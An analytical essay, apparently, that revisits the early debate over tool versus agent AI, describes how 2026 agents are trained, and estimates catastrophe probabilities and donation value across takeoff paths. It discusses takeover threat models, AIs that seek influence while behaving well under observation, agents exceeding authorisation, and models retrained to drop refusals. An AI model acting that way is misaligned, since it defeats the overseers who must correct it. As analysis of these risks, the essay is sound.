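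The second reason is that acting helps an AI learn. Yudkowsky had said before 2012 that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think and what to find out. Karnofsky answered that a tool could work from the data it had and recommend collecting more. Gwern's examples suggest that this would put the tool at a disadvantage. If a robot arm had to learn to grip a cup, a dataset of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that only studied the dataset would have nothing to imitate. A system that controlled the arm could repeat its best attempt with small changes until one worked. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to predict the moves of human Go players, but it became superhuman only after also playing against itself.

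Gwern adds a simple proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer. He notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

Much of this evidence, however, concerns actions that are not dangerous. Gwern counts a program as more of an agent if it chooses which photographs to learn from or how long to think about a question, but neither choice lets it harm anyone. One reader, who worked in high-frequency trading, said his industry used some of the most autonomous AIs but tightly restricted what they could do. The economic argument gives a good reason to expect people to delegate more and more tasks, but it doesn't show that they would give one system unlimited authority over the world.

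The computer scientist Boaz Barak also separated intelligence from agency, in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023). A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, although the forklift has no aims. Similarly, Barak argued, a language model trained to continue text could supply intelligence to any person or AI agent that used it. He estimated that this kind of training took about 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5. He expected people to build agents, but since many agents could use the same model, he expected them to compete with one another rather than a single one to dominate.

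### How companies built today's systems

The language models behind today's agents are neural networks with billions of adjustable weights. Nobody writes their abilities as lines of code. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gives the correct token a probability p, its error is L = −ln p. A probability of 0.2 gives an error of 1.61, and 0.5 gives 0.69.

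The training program then changes each weight w to w − η(∂L/∂w), where ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error L changes as w changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent. Repeated over trillions of tokens, it turns random weights into a model that can write essays and computer programs. The training code can stay the same throughout.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls 2018 to 2023 the era of scaling up pretraining and says OpenAI increased pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Since then, companies have relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. When xAI released Grok 4 in 2025, it said it had used ten times as much computing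 power on reinforcement learning as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Barak's 99.9% figure therefore describes the period before this shift.

Companies also use reinforcement learning to turn a model into an agent. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common sequence. Developers first train the model on examples of tool use, such as web searches and calculator calls. The model then learns by trial and error which tools to use and when. In *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training such agents, the model's actions are tool calls. It uses each result to choose its next action and receives a reward for completing the task or for individual steps.

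One popular method compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model tries four times to fix a bug, and one attempt passes the tests. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the average is 0.25. The successful attempt is 0.75 above the average and the others are 0.25 below it, so training makes the choices in the successful attempt more likely and those in the others less likely. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that methods of this kind commonly rely on gradients. It proposes an alternative that also adjusts the model's weights but doesn't need to calculate gradients for the model.

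For everyday use, companies surround the model with other software. Willison quotes an OpenAI employee's description of Codex, the company's programming agent, as a model plus a "harness" of instructions and tools. The model outputs a request for an action, such as running a test. The software performs the action and returns the result, and the model then outputs its next request. This setup is very close to the master program Tallinn described in 2011.

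### What each side got right

| | The Institute | Karnofsky | Systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of ability | A program rewrites its own code | People work out how humans predict and program it | Gradient descent adjusts the weights, and nobody needs to understand the result |
| Goals | One fixed utility function | The user supplies one for each question | Training shapes behaviour, and the user sets the task |
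| Planning and acting | The AI does both | The AI plans and people act | The AI often does both, one step at a time |
| Who improves the AI | The AI, alone | People with the help of software | People with a growing amount of help from AI |

Neither side foresaw where the ability would come from. Karnofsky got his prediction function in a sense, since pretraining produces a general-purpose predictor, and the early chatbots mostly answered questions. But he had thought that people would probably need to understand intelligence before they could build one, and they did not. The Institute's picture of a weak program editing its own source code fits even less well. A language model's abilities are in its weights, and rewriting the few thousand lines of code that run it would not make it much more intelligent. An AI can improve its successor by writing better training code or producing better data,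 but somebody still has to use computing power to train that successor. Tallinn's comparison with compilers fits today's AI research, and so do the teams of people and computers that Karnofsky expected.

The evidence supports both men on whether turning a tool into an agent is trivial. Writing the loop was easy, and within weeks of gaining access to GPT-3 in June 2020, somebody had connected it to a command line and tried to make it work by itself. Making it work well took more effort. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) describes the step from a text predictor to a versatile agent as a significant technical challenge. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, includes a direct test. Its developers first trained a version on difficult reasoning problems without any examples of tool use. That version did much worse on most agent tests than Qwen, a comparable model given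 the same basic agent training. Adding examples of tool use to pretraining closed much of the gap, and later reinforcement learning became more stable and reached better results.

This supports Karnofsky's view that a system can be good at reasoning without being good at acting. But the developers ran the experiment because they wanted an agent, and they got a much better one by changing the training data. His prediction that reasonable people would not be tempted has proved the weakest part of his case. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large laboratories, now works mostly on reinforcement learning that trains models to complete tasks. Scale AI sells this service and so has an interest in describing it as the future, but xAI's spending supports its account. Yudkowsky and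 Soares say in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on their book's website, that laboratories build agents because users want them and it makes business sense, which is the reason Gwern had given.

Even in 2023 this was not obvious. One reader of the old debate thought both sides had been wrong, because the new models were far more general than Karnofsky expected but hardly agents at all. Another replied that companies were moving toward agents by default. He said he would count himself very wrong if, in five years, the best systems still could not carry out long series of actions without a human. About three years later, METR's time-horizon measurements showed that companies had built such agents.

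Karnofsky was right that software can separate planning from acting. A programming agent's harness can show each command to the user and wait for approval, or run it immediately. The same model works in both modes, so users who want a tool can have one. But they would have to read and understand every command, which takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

His prediction that such a system would be transparent was less accurate. His program would have listed its options with a score for each, but a neural network has no such list. A model can generate an explanation of its answer, but the explanation may not match the calculation that produced the answer. Yudkowsky's doubts about the report have therefore held up well, although he had a different kind of program in mind.

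In 2012 Karnofsky also asked the Institute to name a way of building AGI that would let programmers design its goals by hand but would not let them make it report instead of act. Gradient descent does almost the opposite, because programmers can easily have a model report instead of act but cannot write a fixed goal into the network, as the Institute had hoped to do. They can only reward some behaviour and hope that the model has learned what they intended. In 2026 some AI agents went beyond what people had authorised them to do, without first having to rewrite their own source code.

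## What doubts about the path do to the probability of catastrophe

The AI agents that exceeded their authority in 2026 had not gone through a hard takeoff, so AI that arrives in a way the Institute did not expect can cause at least some trouble. A critic who finds the Institute's path unlikely still has to ask how unlikely the whole path is and how dangerous the other paths are.

### Kruel's five premises

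The simplest argument for a low probability is that the path needs many things to be true at once. Alexander Kruel, a critic of the Institute, made this argument in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, where he called the case for a hard takeoff "strongly conjunctive". A conjunctive argument needs all of its claims to be true, while a disjunctive one needs only one of them. Kruel listed five premises:

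1. Fast, and therefore dangerous, recursive self-improvement is logically possible.
2. It is physically possible.
3. It is economically feasible.
4. It is the default outcome once somebody creates an AGI.
5. People develop AGI quickly.

He gave reasons to doubt most of them. On logical possibility, he cited Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who acknowledged that even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from extra computing power. On economic feasibility, he gave the example of antimatter. Producing antimatter is physically possible, and half a gram would make a bomb as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but he cited an estimate that making that much would take two billion years.

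Kruel also doubted that intelligence alone brings power. He imagined sending a hundred leading scientists and military strategists back to ancient Rome with machine guns. They would know far more than the Romans but would run out of ammunition and have no industry to make more. An AI would likewise need factories and workers, and he thought its makers would notice if it tried to build a company like Intel. He also argued against catastrophe as the default outcome, because engineers normally set limits. If Apple built a machine to answer questions, it would want good answers in a reasonable time, not a machine that used up the universe's resources to make sure that 1 + 1 = 2.

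The probability of an explosion is then the probability that all five premises hold. Kruel wrote it as follows, using "foom", the slang for a hard takeoff, and ∧ for "and":

P(FOOM) = P(P1 ∧ P2 ∧ P3 ∧ P4 ∧ P5)

He did not put numbers on the premises. If each has a probability of 0.7 and they are independent, learning that one is true doesn't change the probability of the others. The probability that all five are true is then 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so someone who finds every premise likely should still expect no explosion.

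But premises about the same subject are rarely independent. Suppose five colleagues each have a 70% chance of reaching a meeting on time. The chance that all five arrive on time is about 17% if they travel separately, but 70% if they are on the same plane. The probability that every premise is true is the product of each premise's probability given that the earlier ones are true. If the first premise has a probability of 0.7, and each of the four later ones has a probability of 0.9 given those before it, the product is 0.7 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.46.

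Kruel's P3 implies P1 and P2, because anything economically feasible is physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible. If P3 has a probability of 0.7, so does the combination of all three. Multiplying by 0.7 for P4 and again for P5 gives 0.34, twice the original figure.

P5 arguably doesn't belong in the calculation, because people could take fifty years to build an AGI that then improved itself in a week. Kruel included it because slow development might let people learn from small mistakes. That is a reason to expect less harm from AI, but it doesn't make an intelligence explosion less likely.

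### How multiplying can mislead

Yudkowsky later used the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for the mistake of making an event look improbable by splitting it into many steps. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains how it works. People find moderate probabilities reasonable, so an estimate of 80% for a step attracts little criticism even if the true figure is higher. Over enough steps, these small errors compound into a large one. If ten steps each have a true conditional probability of 95%, the event has a 60% chance of happening, but someone who puts each step at 80% will get 11%.

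The multiplication is sound, and Yudkowsky's warning is no reason to ignore Kruel's premises. Anyone who rejects a figure of 17% should be able to point to a premise that deserves a higher probability once the earlier ones are true. P2 obviously does, because it would be strange for P1 to be false if P2 were true. The case for P4 is much less obvious, because the owners of an AGI that could improve itself explosively might not let it.

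People can make the opposite mistake with disjunctive arguments by listing many routes to a disaster, giving each a modest probability, and treating them as independent. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a 65% chance of disaster. But the routes may share a requirement. If every route needs an AI with harmful goals, and the chance that anyone builds one is 20%, the total can't exceed 20%, however many routes there are.

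### Several routes to the same outcome

Muehlhauser answered the objection that catastrophe depends on a conjunction of claims by arguing that several paths lead to the same outcome. In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, he based his case for the danger on two claims, neither of which involves an intelligence explosion. The first is that machines will eventually do most tasks, because they are easier to copy and modify than human workers. The second is that they will not necessarily do things that people like. His two other claims, about whether work on the problem would help, matter more for the value of a donation.

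Muehlhauser also described a sudden transition that would need no self-improvement. Hardware might become good enough for AGI long before anyone worked out the software. Once someone did, a great many computers would be ready to run it, and the world could go from one autonomous AI to ten billion at the speed of copying a file. He called this a computing overhang.

He also argued that even if the first six teams to build powerful AI were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might build an agent and destroy the world. If each of seven teams independently had a 10% chance of doing this, there would be a 52% chance that at least one would. In practice the teams would copy one another's methods and perhaps their precautions, so their risks would not be independent. The first six teams would also have powerful tools that could help them stop the seventh.

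Muehlhauser's argument still requires three things to happen: machines take over most tasks, some of them act against human interests, and people fail to correct them. But it needs fewer specific claims than the Institute's path. He showed that a person can reject recursive self-improvement and still have reason to worry, but he didn't show how much of the original worry should remain.

### Tallinn's "too many ANDs"

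Tallinn had already used the argument from conjunction against Karnofsky in June 2011, when he tried to sum up Karnofsky's view. Barring a disruption such as a nuclear war, Karnofsky seemed to be at least 99% confident that the first AGI would be a tool like the Google Maps AGI, *and* that the tool would have no harmful side effects, *and* that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of all three being true below 10% on the "too many ANDs" heuristic alone, and probably below 1% after considering other evidence, according to Karnofsky and Tallinn.

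If the three claims were independent, each would need a probability of about 99.7% for all three to have a 99% chance of being true. For that chance to fall below 10%, their probabilities would have to average less than about 46%. Tallinn's heuristic therefore requires either substantial doubt about each claim or very strong doubt about one. The claims are also likely to be true together, since developers careful enough to build a tool would probably be careful about its side effects too.

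Karnofsky replied that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough for now. He then made a correction that changes what the 99% means. The tool took up most of the probability he gave to AGI scenarios, but he thought those scenarios together were much less likely than two other outcomes. The most likely outcome, in his view, was that narrow AI, which is very good at only some kinds of task, would make the Institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI. He also saw a strong possibility that everyone had the framework wrong and the conversation would seem silly in fifty years.

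The table collects the estimates the two men gave in their 2011 exchange.

| Claim | Tallinn | Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives within two decades | At least 10% | Tallinn's estimate did not sound unreasonable |
| A hard takeoff happens this century | Double digits | No figure |
| Narrow AI prevents AGI | More than trivial, but well below 50% | No figure |
| People with narrow AI make the Institute's work obsolete before AGI | Possible | Overwhelmingly likely |
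| The first AGI is a tool, has no side effects and does not lead to another kind | Below 10%, probably below 1% | Very likely, if AGI comes first |
| An AGI disaster kills us | Double digits | No figure |

Karnofsky mostly addressed whether the Institute's work would be useful, and he never gave an overall probability of catastrophe. The Institute's research could become obsolete and AI could still be very dangerous. He told Tallinn that even a tool AI would be extremely dangerous if misused. A donor who accepted his view of how AI would develop would therefore have learned little about how safe he thought the future was.

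Karnofsky also pointed out that one can rephrase any prediction as a long string of conditions. He thought the Institute's usefulness depended on many questionable claims, and Tallinn thought the same about the harmless tool. Both were right, because any detailed account of the future is improbable. Counting the conditions in one scenario can't show which of two scenarios is likelier, or how probable an outcome is when both might lead to it.

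### Adding up the paths

The law of total probability gets around this problem by considering every path together. It multiplies the probability of each path by the probability of catastrophe if that path occurs, and adds the results:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(path) × P(catastrophe given path)

The paths must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 1. The figures in the next table are invented to show how the calculation works. The postulated path is the Institute's. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, a small team on that path would need very little computing power. On the gradual path, AI speeds up AI research over years at many companies. On the path without feedback, people build powerful AI mainly through their own research and larger computers.

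| Path | Probability of the path | Probability of catastrophe on it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postulated path | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Gradual feedback across many projects | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Powerful AI without feedback | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| No powerful AI | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.18 |

Suppose a critic persuades you that the postulated path has a probability of only 0.05, and you move the other 0.15 to the gradual path. The postulated path now contributes 0.025 and the gradual path 0.0825. The total falls from 0.18 to about 0.13, a drop of 29%. If only the postulated path had been dangerous, the same shift would have reduced the total from 0.10 to 0.025, a drop of 75%.

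The probability of catastrophe falls by the probability you move multiplied by the difference in danger between the two paths, here 0.15 × (0.5 − 0.15). Most of the danger can therefore remain even if a critic is completely right about the path. If you ruled out the postulated path and moved its whole 0.2 to the gradual path, the total would still be 0.11.

The size of the reduction also depends on where the probability goes. If you moved the 0.15 to "no powerful AI" instead, the total would fall by 42%. A sceptic could reasonably have done that in 2012. By 2026 companies had built agents that did hours of skilled work, so doubts about the Institute's path were much weaker evidence that powerful AI would never come. That progress is also a reason to lower the probability of "no powerful AI". Moving 0.15 from there to the gradual path would add about 0.02 to the probability of catastrophe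 and undo more than two-fifths of the reduction from doubting the Institute's path.

Real scenarios fit these rows less neatly. A computing overhang would make AI's arrival sudden even without feedback, so it belongs in the row for powerful AI without feedback, and someone who took it seriously might raise the 0.1 there. Karnofsky's possibility that the whole framework is wrong has no row, and nobody can say with much confidence how dangerous an unimagined future would be. But the calculation does show that the probability of catastrophe on the gradual path is the figure that matters most to the critic's case.

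### Takeover by large numbers of ordinary AIs

Karnofsky himself came to argue that AI could overpower humanity without an intelligence explosion. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, he wrote that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He argued that AIs with only roughly human skills could do this if they shared the aim of taking power and had a population comparable to humanity's or larger. In that case, he concluded, "we've got a civilization-level problem".

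The numbers are plausible because training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that finishes training can use the same computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky called this prospect a "population explosion" in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*. It resembles the computing overhang that Muehlhauser had described eleven years earlier in his reply to Karnofsky.

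The argument shows that AIs could win if they tried, but not that they would try. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* considers a scenario in which Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AIs are doing scientific research when they turn on their employers. It objects that the scenario seems to ignore the likely geopolitics and messiness of the time. For instance, an uprising at an American company might also have to defeat Chinese AIs that did not share its aims. But rivalry could also make countries slow to cooperate against an uprising.

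Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, also thinks that AI could take over without a sudden leap in ability. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, he expects a soft takeoff that changes society gradually. He repeats an argument by the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall that an AI trying to become a superpower by itself would have to outdo the whole world economy, so it would do better to specialise and sell its services. But an AI that sold its services widely would end up running on computers everywhere. Tomasik thinks that an AI of only human ability might then be able to seize vital infrastructure, and he finds this more plausible than a rapidly self-improving superintelligence.

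The gradual path weakens Kruel's comparison with ancient Rome. His time travellers fail because they have no industry behind them. On the gradual path, companies and governments give AI systems access to industry because the systems are useful there. By the time those systems could take over, they might already be running the industry they would need to do it.

### Losing control without a battle

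Christiano expected a slow takeoff but still thought it could end very badly. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argued that the familiar picture of a malicious AI surprising its creators and quickly overpowering everyone was probably wrong, and he described two other ways to fail.

One risk comes from training AI to pursue what people can measure. It is easier to reward a system for reducing the number of reported crimes than for making people safer, and the system could learn to discourage reporting without making anyone safer. Early on, people notice such problems and change the target. As AI does more of the work and the world gets harder to understand, their corrections may become less and less effective, until people have little influence over where society is going.

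The other scenario involves AI systems that seek influence. Training might produce some of these by accident, because it rewards good performance and a system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well while people are watching. They could stay useful for years. Then a war or some other shock might make many of them fail at once, when people could no longer manage without them. Like the Institute's scenario, this one requires AIs with bad goals, but they are spread throughout the economy instead of one being in charge of the world.

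*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI tried to seize it. Governments and companies serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and buy things. A government that received most of its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens, much as governments with large oil revenues do now. Its officials might then ignore the public even if no AI had deceived those officials. The paper also argues that economic, political and cultural changes could reinforce one another and leave humanity permanently without influence.

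That would be an existential catastrophe if the loss were permanent and destroyed most of humanity's potential. Both conditions are hard to establish. People have lost political power and regained it, though usually when rulers still needed their labour or their armies. The scenario also assumes that voters who can see what is happening fail to stop it while they still have votes. Human influence seems more likely to decline than to disappear for good, so this path may deserve a much lower conditional probability than an AI takeover.

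### Danger from people who control AI

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen thinks people pay too much attention in this debate to whether AI escapes control. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the main danger is the power superhuman AI would give to whoever used it. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. Bostrom had called this possibility the vulnerable world hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, an AI that speeds up science might find a recipe centuries before people would have, or one they would have missed.

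Nielsen's example of a group that might use it is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders tried to bring about the end of the world and made several attacks with chemical and biological weapons, which killed dozens of people, far fewer than they intended. Nielsen worries that AI would give such groups the competence Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

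He doubts that companies can prevent this by training their models to refuse. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that for a few hundred dollars he could retrain a published model to be far more helpful with dangerous biology. Even if every laboratory learned to give AI the right goals, armies and criminals could still have models that obeyed them. This danger applies to Karnofsky's tool as much as to an agent.

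However, Nielsen uses "existential risk" as shorthand that also covers disasters that would "only" kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. Most of those would leave survivors who could rebuild. Muehlhauser argued in 2012 that people with food and water in underground bunkers could outlive many such disasters, whereas a hostile superintelligence could look for the survivors. A donor concerned with existential risk in the strict sense should therefore count only part of the danger Nielsen describes.

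An intelligence explosion could bring similar problems. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that society would have to deal with many rapid developments, and so rejects the common view that everything depends on whether AI has the right goals. The 0.5 for the postulated path should include these dangers. Adding human misuse to every row raises the total, but it narrows the gap between the paths only if it adds more risk on the gradual path than on the postulated one.

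### Whether the path matters at all

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) do not think their case depends on how powerful AI arrives. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that recursive self-improvement is reasonably likely, but that their argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. A fast takeoff would leave less time to act, but in their view a slow one would end the same way.

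In the example, they would put almost the same very high probability of catastrophe in every row where somebody builds superintelligence, so moving probability between those rows would barely change the overall probability of catastrophe. Critics have to show that a slower path is safer before they can use doubts about the path against this view.

According to a review on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The path affects all three, but especially the last. Christiano had made much the same point in a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on the Alignment Forum. He wrote that the main disagreement about takeoff was not about what a superintelligence would do once it existed.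 Two people who agree about that can still differ about the danger if one expects ten years of useful warning and the other expects a week.

### The chance to learn from early failures

A slower path is safer mainly because people have time to see something go wrong and fix it. The invented figures in the example assume a large effect, with a probability of catastrophe of 0.5 on the postulated path and 0.15 on the gradual one. If the paths differed in no other way, learning from early failures would have to remove 70% of the danger. The table shows how the total probability of catastrophe changes under other assumptions. In each case, a probability of 0.15 moves from the postulated path to the gradual one, as before.

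| Share of danger that learning removes | Probability of catastrophe on the gradual path | Total before the move | Total after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 48% |
| 70% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 29% |
| 30% | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 9% |
| None | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0% |

History gives some reason for optimism. Nielsen, who is worried himself, says that societies usually allow a new technology and then respond to problems as they come up. He thinks this has worked for thousands of inventions, and cites the treaty that protected the ozone layer. People sometimes respond before anything has gone wrong, as they did with mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Scientists who had been working towards them published a warning and gave up the work.

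Public attention can also arrive sooner than experts expect. Tomasik wrote in 2014 that awareness of AI risk might build gradually or follow a sudden shock. In February 2015 he added that almost every major news outlet was already discussing the subject, far sooner than he had imagined.

But Nielsen also lists asbestos, leaded petrol and climate change, which societies handled badly. In each case the damage built up slowly while somebody profited. The failures that Christiano and Kulveit et al. describe share these features. An economy that slowly stops needing people would never produce a single accident that forced everyone to act, and each step would profit the company that took it. Even plenty of time would help less against this kind of danger.

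Companies also do not always change course after an obvious failure. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project gives the example of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. xAI briefly withdrew it and then restored it, and millions of people kept using it to check facts. The group argues from this that the most aggressive companies set the pace of adoption, whatever cautious ones do.

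The Grok episode was embarrassing but did little lasting harm, so it is weak evidence about how people would respond if an AI killed thousands. It suggests that a failure has to do serious harm before anyone slows down. A useful warning would then have to be severe enough to change behaviour but not so severe that nobody can recover, which is a fairly narrow range.

An AI that behaved well until it was powerful would give no such warning, as the Institute argued from the start. Companies could also become good at repairing faults after they appear without getting better at preventing them, so a record of successful repairs would not show that a company could prevent a fault it had to get right the first time. Learning should help most with ordinary faults and visible misuse, and least with concealed goals or a slow loss of influence. Someone who thinks most of the danger on the gradual path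 comes from ordinary faults and visible misuse can reasonably cut their estimate of the probability of catastrophe a good deal when they stop expecting a hard takeoff, while someone who fears concealed goals should cut it much less.

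## What doubts about the path do to the value of a donation

Doubts that powerful AI would arrive as the Singularity Institute expected can lower the value of a donation to the Institute by more than they lower the expected danger. In 2011 a donation paid for particular work, much of it groundwork for a theory of Friendly AI. If powerful AI turned out to work differently from the kind the Institute had in mind, it might still be dangerous, but its builders might have no use for the theory.

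### The value of a gift as a sum over paths

To value a gift, a donor can go through the paths that AI might take, multiply four quantities for each one, and add up the results:

Value of a gift = Σ P(path) × P(work still relevant on that path) × risk reduction per dollar × what is at stake

Work is still relevant if people can use it to make AI safer when powerful AI arrives. The path probabilities in the table come from the example in the previous section, and the relevance figures are invented. The last column shows what happens if a critic persuades the donor to move 0.15 of probability from the postulated path to the gradual one.

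| Path | Probability | Chance the work is relevant | Relevant share | Relevant share after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postulated path | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| Gradual feedback across many projects | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0275 |
| Powerful AI without feedback | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| No powerful AI | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.09 | 0.0525 |

The relevant share falls by 42%, and so does the value of the gift if the other two quantities stay the same. The same change reduced the probability of catastrophe by only 29%, because in these examples the gradual path is 30% as dangerous as the postulated path, while the Institute's work is only a sixth as likely to be relevant there. The more closely a charity has fitted its work to one path, the more value a gift to it loses when that path looks less likely.

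The value of the gift may fall by more than 42%. The calculation assumes that relevant work lowers the probability of catastrophe by the same amount on every path. If the work instead removes the same fraction of the danger on every path, it achieves less where the danger is smaller. With the earlier danger figures of 0.5, 0.15 and 0.1, the value of the gift then falls by 63%.

A gift for work that would help on any path loses much less value. Suppose it pays for persuading AI researchers to take safety seriously, and this work has a 15% chance of being relevant on each of the three paths to powerful AI. The relevant share is then 0.12 both before and after the move.

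To turn these shares into lives, suppose that $1,000 of relevant work lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100 million, and count only the 7 billion people alive in 2011. The gift saves 6.3 expected lives before the move and about 3.7 after it. But nobody knows whether one in 100 million is right to within a factor of a thousand. Even a donor who accepted everything the critics said about the path could be far more uncertain about how much the work would achieve than about the path itself.

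### Karnofsky's concession

Karnofsky's case against donating depended much more on relevance than on danger. In his 2012 essay, he listed three further doubts about the Institute's scenario: AGI might not be close enough to matter yet, it might be less powerful than the Institute thought, and even a very powerful one might negotiate with people instead of attacking them. He compared the last case to humans and mosquitoes. People are far more intelligent than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of them in many places, but haven't managed it, and might prefer a deal if mosquitoes could make one.

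Karnofsky then conceded that if these had been his only objections, he would have found the Institute's case strong and its scenario likely enough to be worth investing in. A donor who doubts only the timing, power or hostility of AI therefore can't cite him as a reason not to give. He rejected the Institute because he thought its theory would be useless or harmful, and because he doubted the organisation.

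### Why he expected the work to become useless

Karnofsky saw an over 90% chance that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He separately put the chance that a Friendly AGI would turn out badly at over 90%. The relevant share of 0.09 in the example fits the first estimate, since it implies a 91% chance that the work is irrelevant. A gift is then worth about a tenth of what it would be worth if the work were certain to be relevant. With billions of lives at stake, even this large discount does not by itself settle whether the gift is worthwhile.

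Karnofsky had explained his main reason to Tallinn in June 2011. He argued that by the time anyone could use knowledge about AGI, somebody would probably have built a tool that could produce the same knowledge far more efficiently. When Tallinn asked for a plausible scenario, Karnofsky imagined a specialised AI that did philosophy at a superhuman level and quickly surpassed everything the Institute had written. He also imagined an AI for psychology and social science, which might show that a theory of Friendliness would have almost no effect on the people who eventually built an AGI. He expected several revolutionary narrow AIs to come first even if AGI arrived within twenty years, so his argument did not depend on AGI being many years away.

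The theory could also become unnecessary without such a tool. Karnofsky had the impression that the programmers of IBM's Watson could judge its intelligence only by checking whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. If developers always measure intelligence by how helpful a program is, they might build good behaviour into an AGI without treating it as a separate problem.

Amodei raised a deeper doubt in the phone call published by Karnofsky and Tallinn. He said the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply at all to what actually happened, so he distrusted Tallinn's analogy of defusing a bomb. Karnofsky accepted that there was a bomb but said that nobody on the call knew anything about bombs, and that a bomb squad might or might not be on its way. He said that people who knew so little would not help the squad by thinking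 up ideas for it, and that they had other important problems to work on.

A commenter on LessWrong made a similar point by imagining humanitarians in 1910 who wanted to protect the world from future discoveries in physics. They knew about radioactivity but could hardly have foreseen chain reactions or uranium enrichment. They might have secured the radioactive materials of their day, but physicists went on to find new ones and governments kept secret stockpiles. He thought the group would have done more good by trying to prevent the First World War. He allowed, however, that an experienced team, ready when the danger came, might do better than one that started from nothing.

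### Tallinn's replies

Tallinn thought there was a real chance that the Institute's work would stay relevant. He compared humanity to a patient with a terminal disease. The patient can't be sure that now is the best time to look for a cure, but doing nothing is worse.

He also argued that the work would be useful even if the first AGI was a tool like the Google Maps AGI. Its developers would be more likely to take precautions if they had heard of the problem, and they could use whatever safety techniques already existed. Karnofsky answered that such a tool needed a different kind of safety, because the danger came from greedy or malicious users. He thought those users would ignore research on Friendliness, while users who accepted checks from others would be safe without it.

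Tallinn's best evidence was that the Institute raised awareness. He said developers of narrow AI usually knew nothing about the dangers of AGI, and those who knew of them had often learned through the Institute. He called pointing out the problem its most important contribution "by far" and admitted he knew little about its research output. Yet he wanted the staff to concentrate on building safety tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AGI if it behaved unexpectedly.

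By the formula, donations may have done more good by raising awareness than by funding theory. A technique for one kind of program is useful only if people build that kind, whereas developers who know that AI can be dangerous can look for the danger in whatever they build. A donor who shared Karnofsky's doubts could reasonably have valued the Institute more for its publicity than for its theory. But at the end of 2012, the Institute sold its conference and turned to research.

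### A test of the prediction in 2026

Karnofsky's prediction that narrow AI would overtake human safety research is now partly testable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 correct ten faults in smaller language models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong).

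Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. It then received a score, which measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour the method had closed, and used the result to choose its next attempt.

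For comparison, 28 people who averaged two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their proposals covered seven of the faults, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150 an hour.

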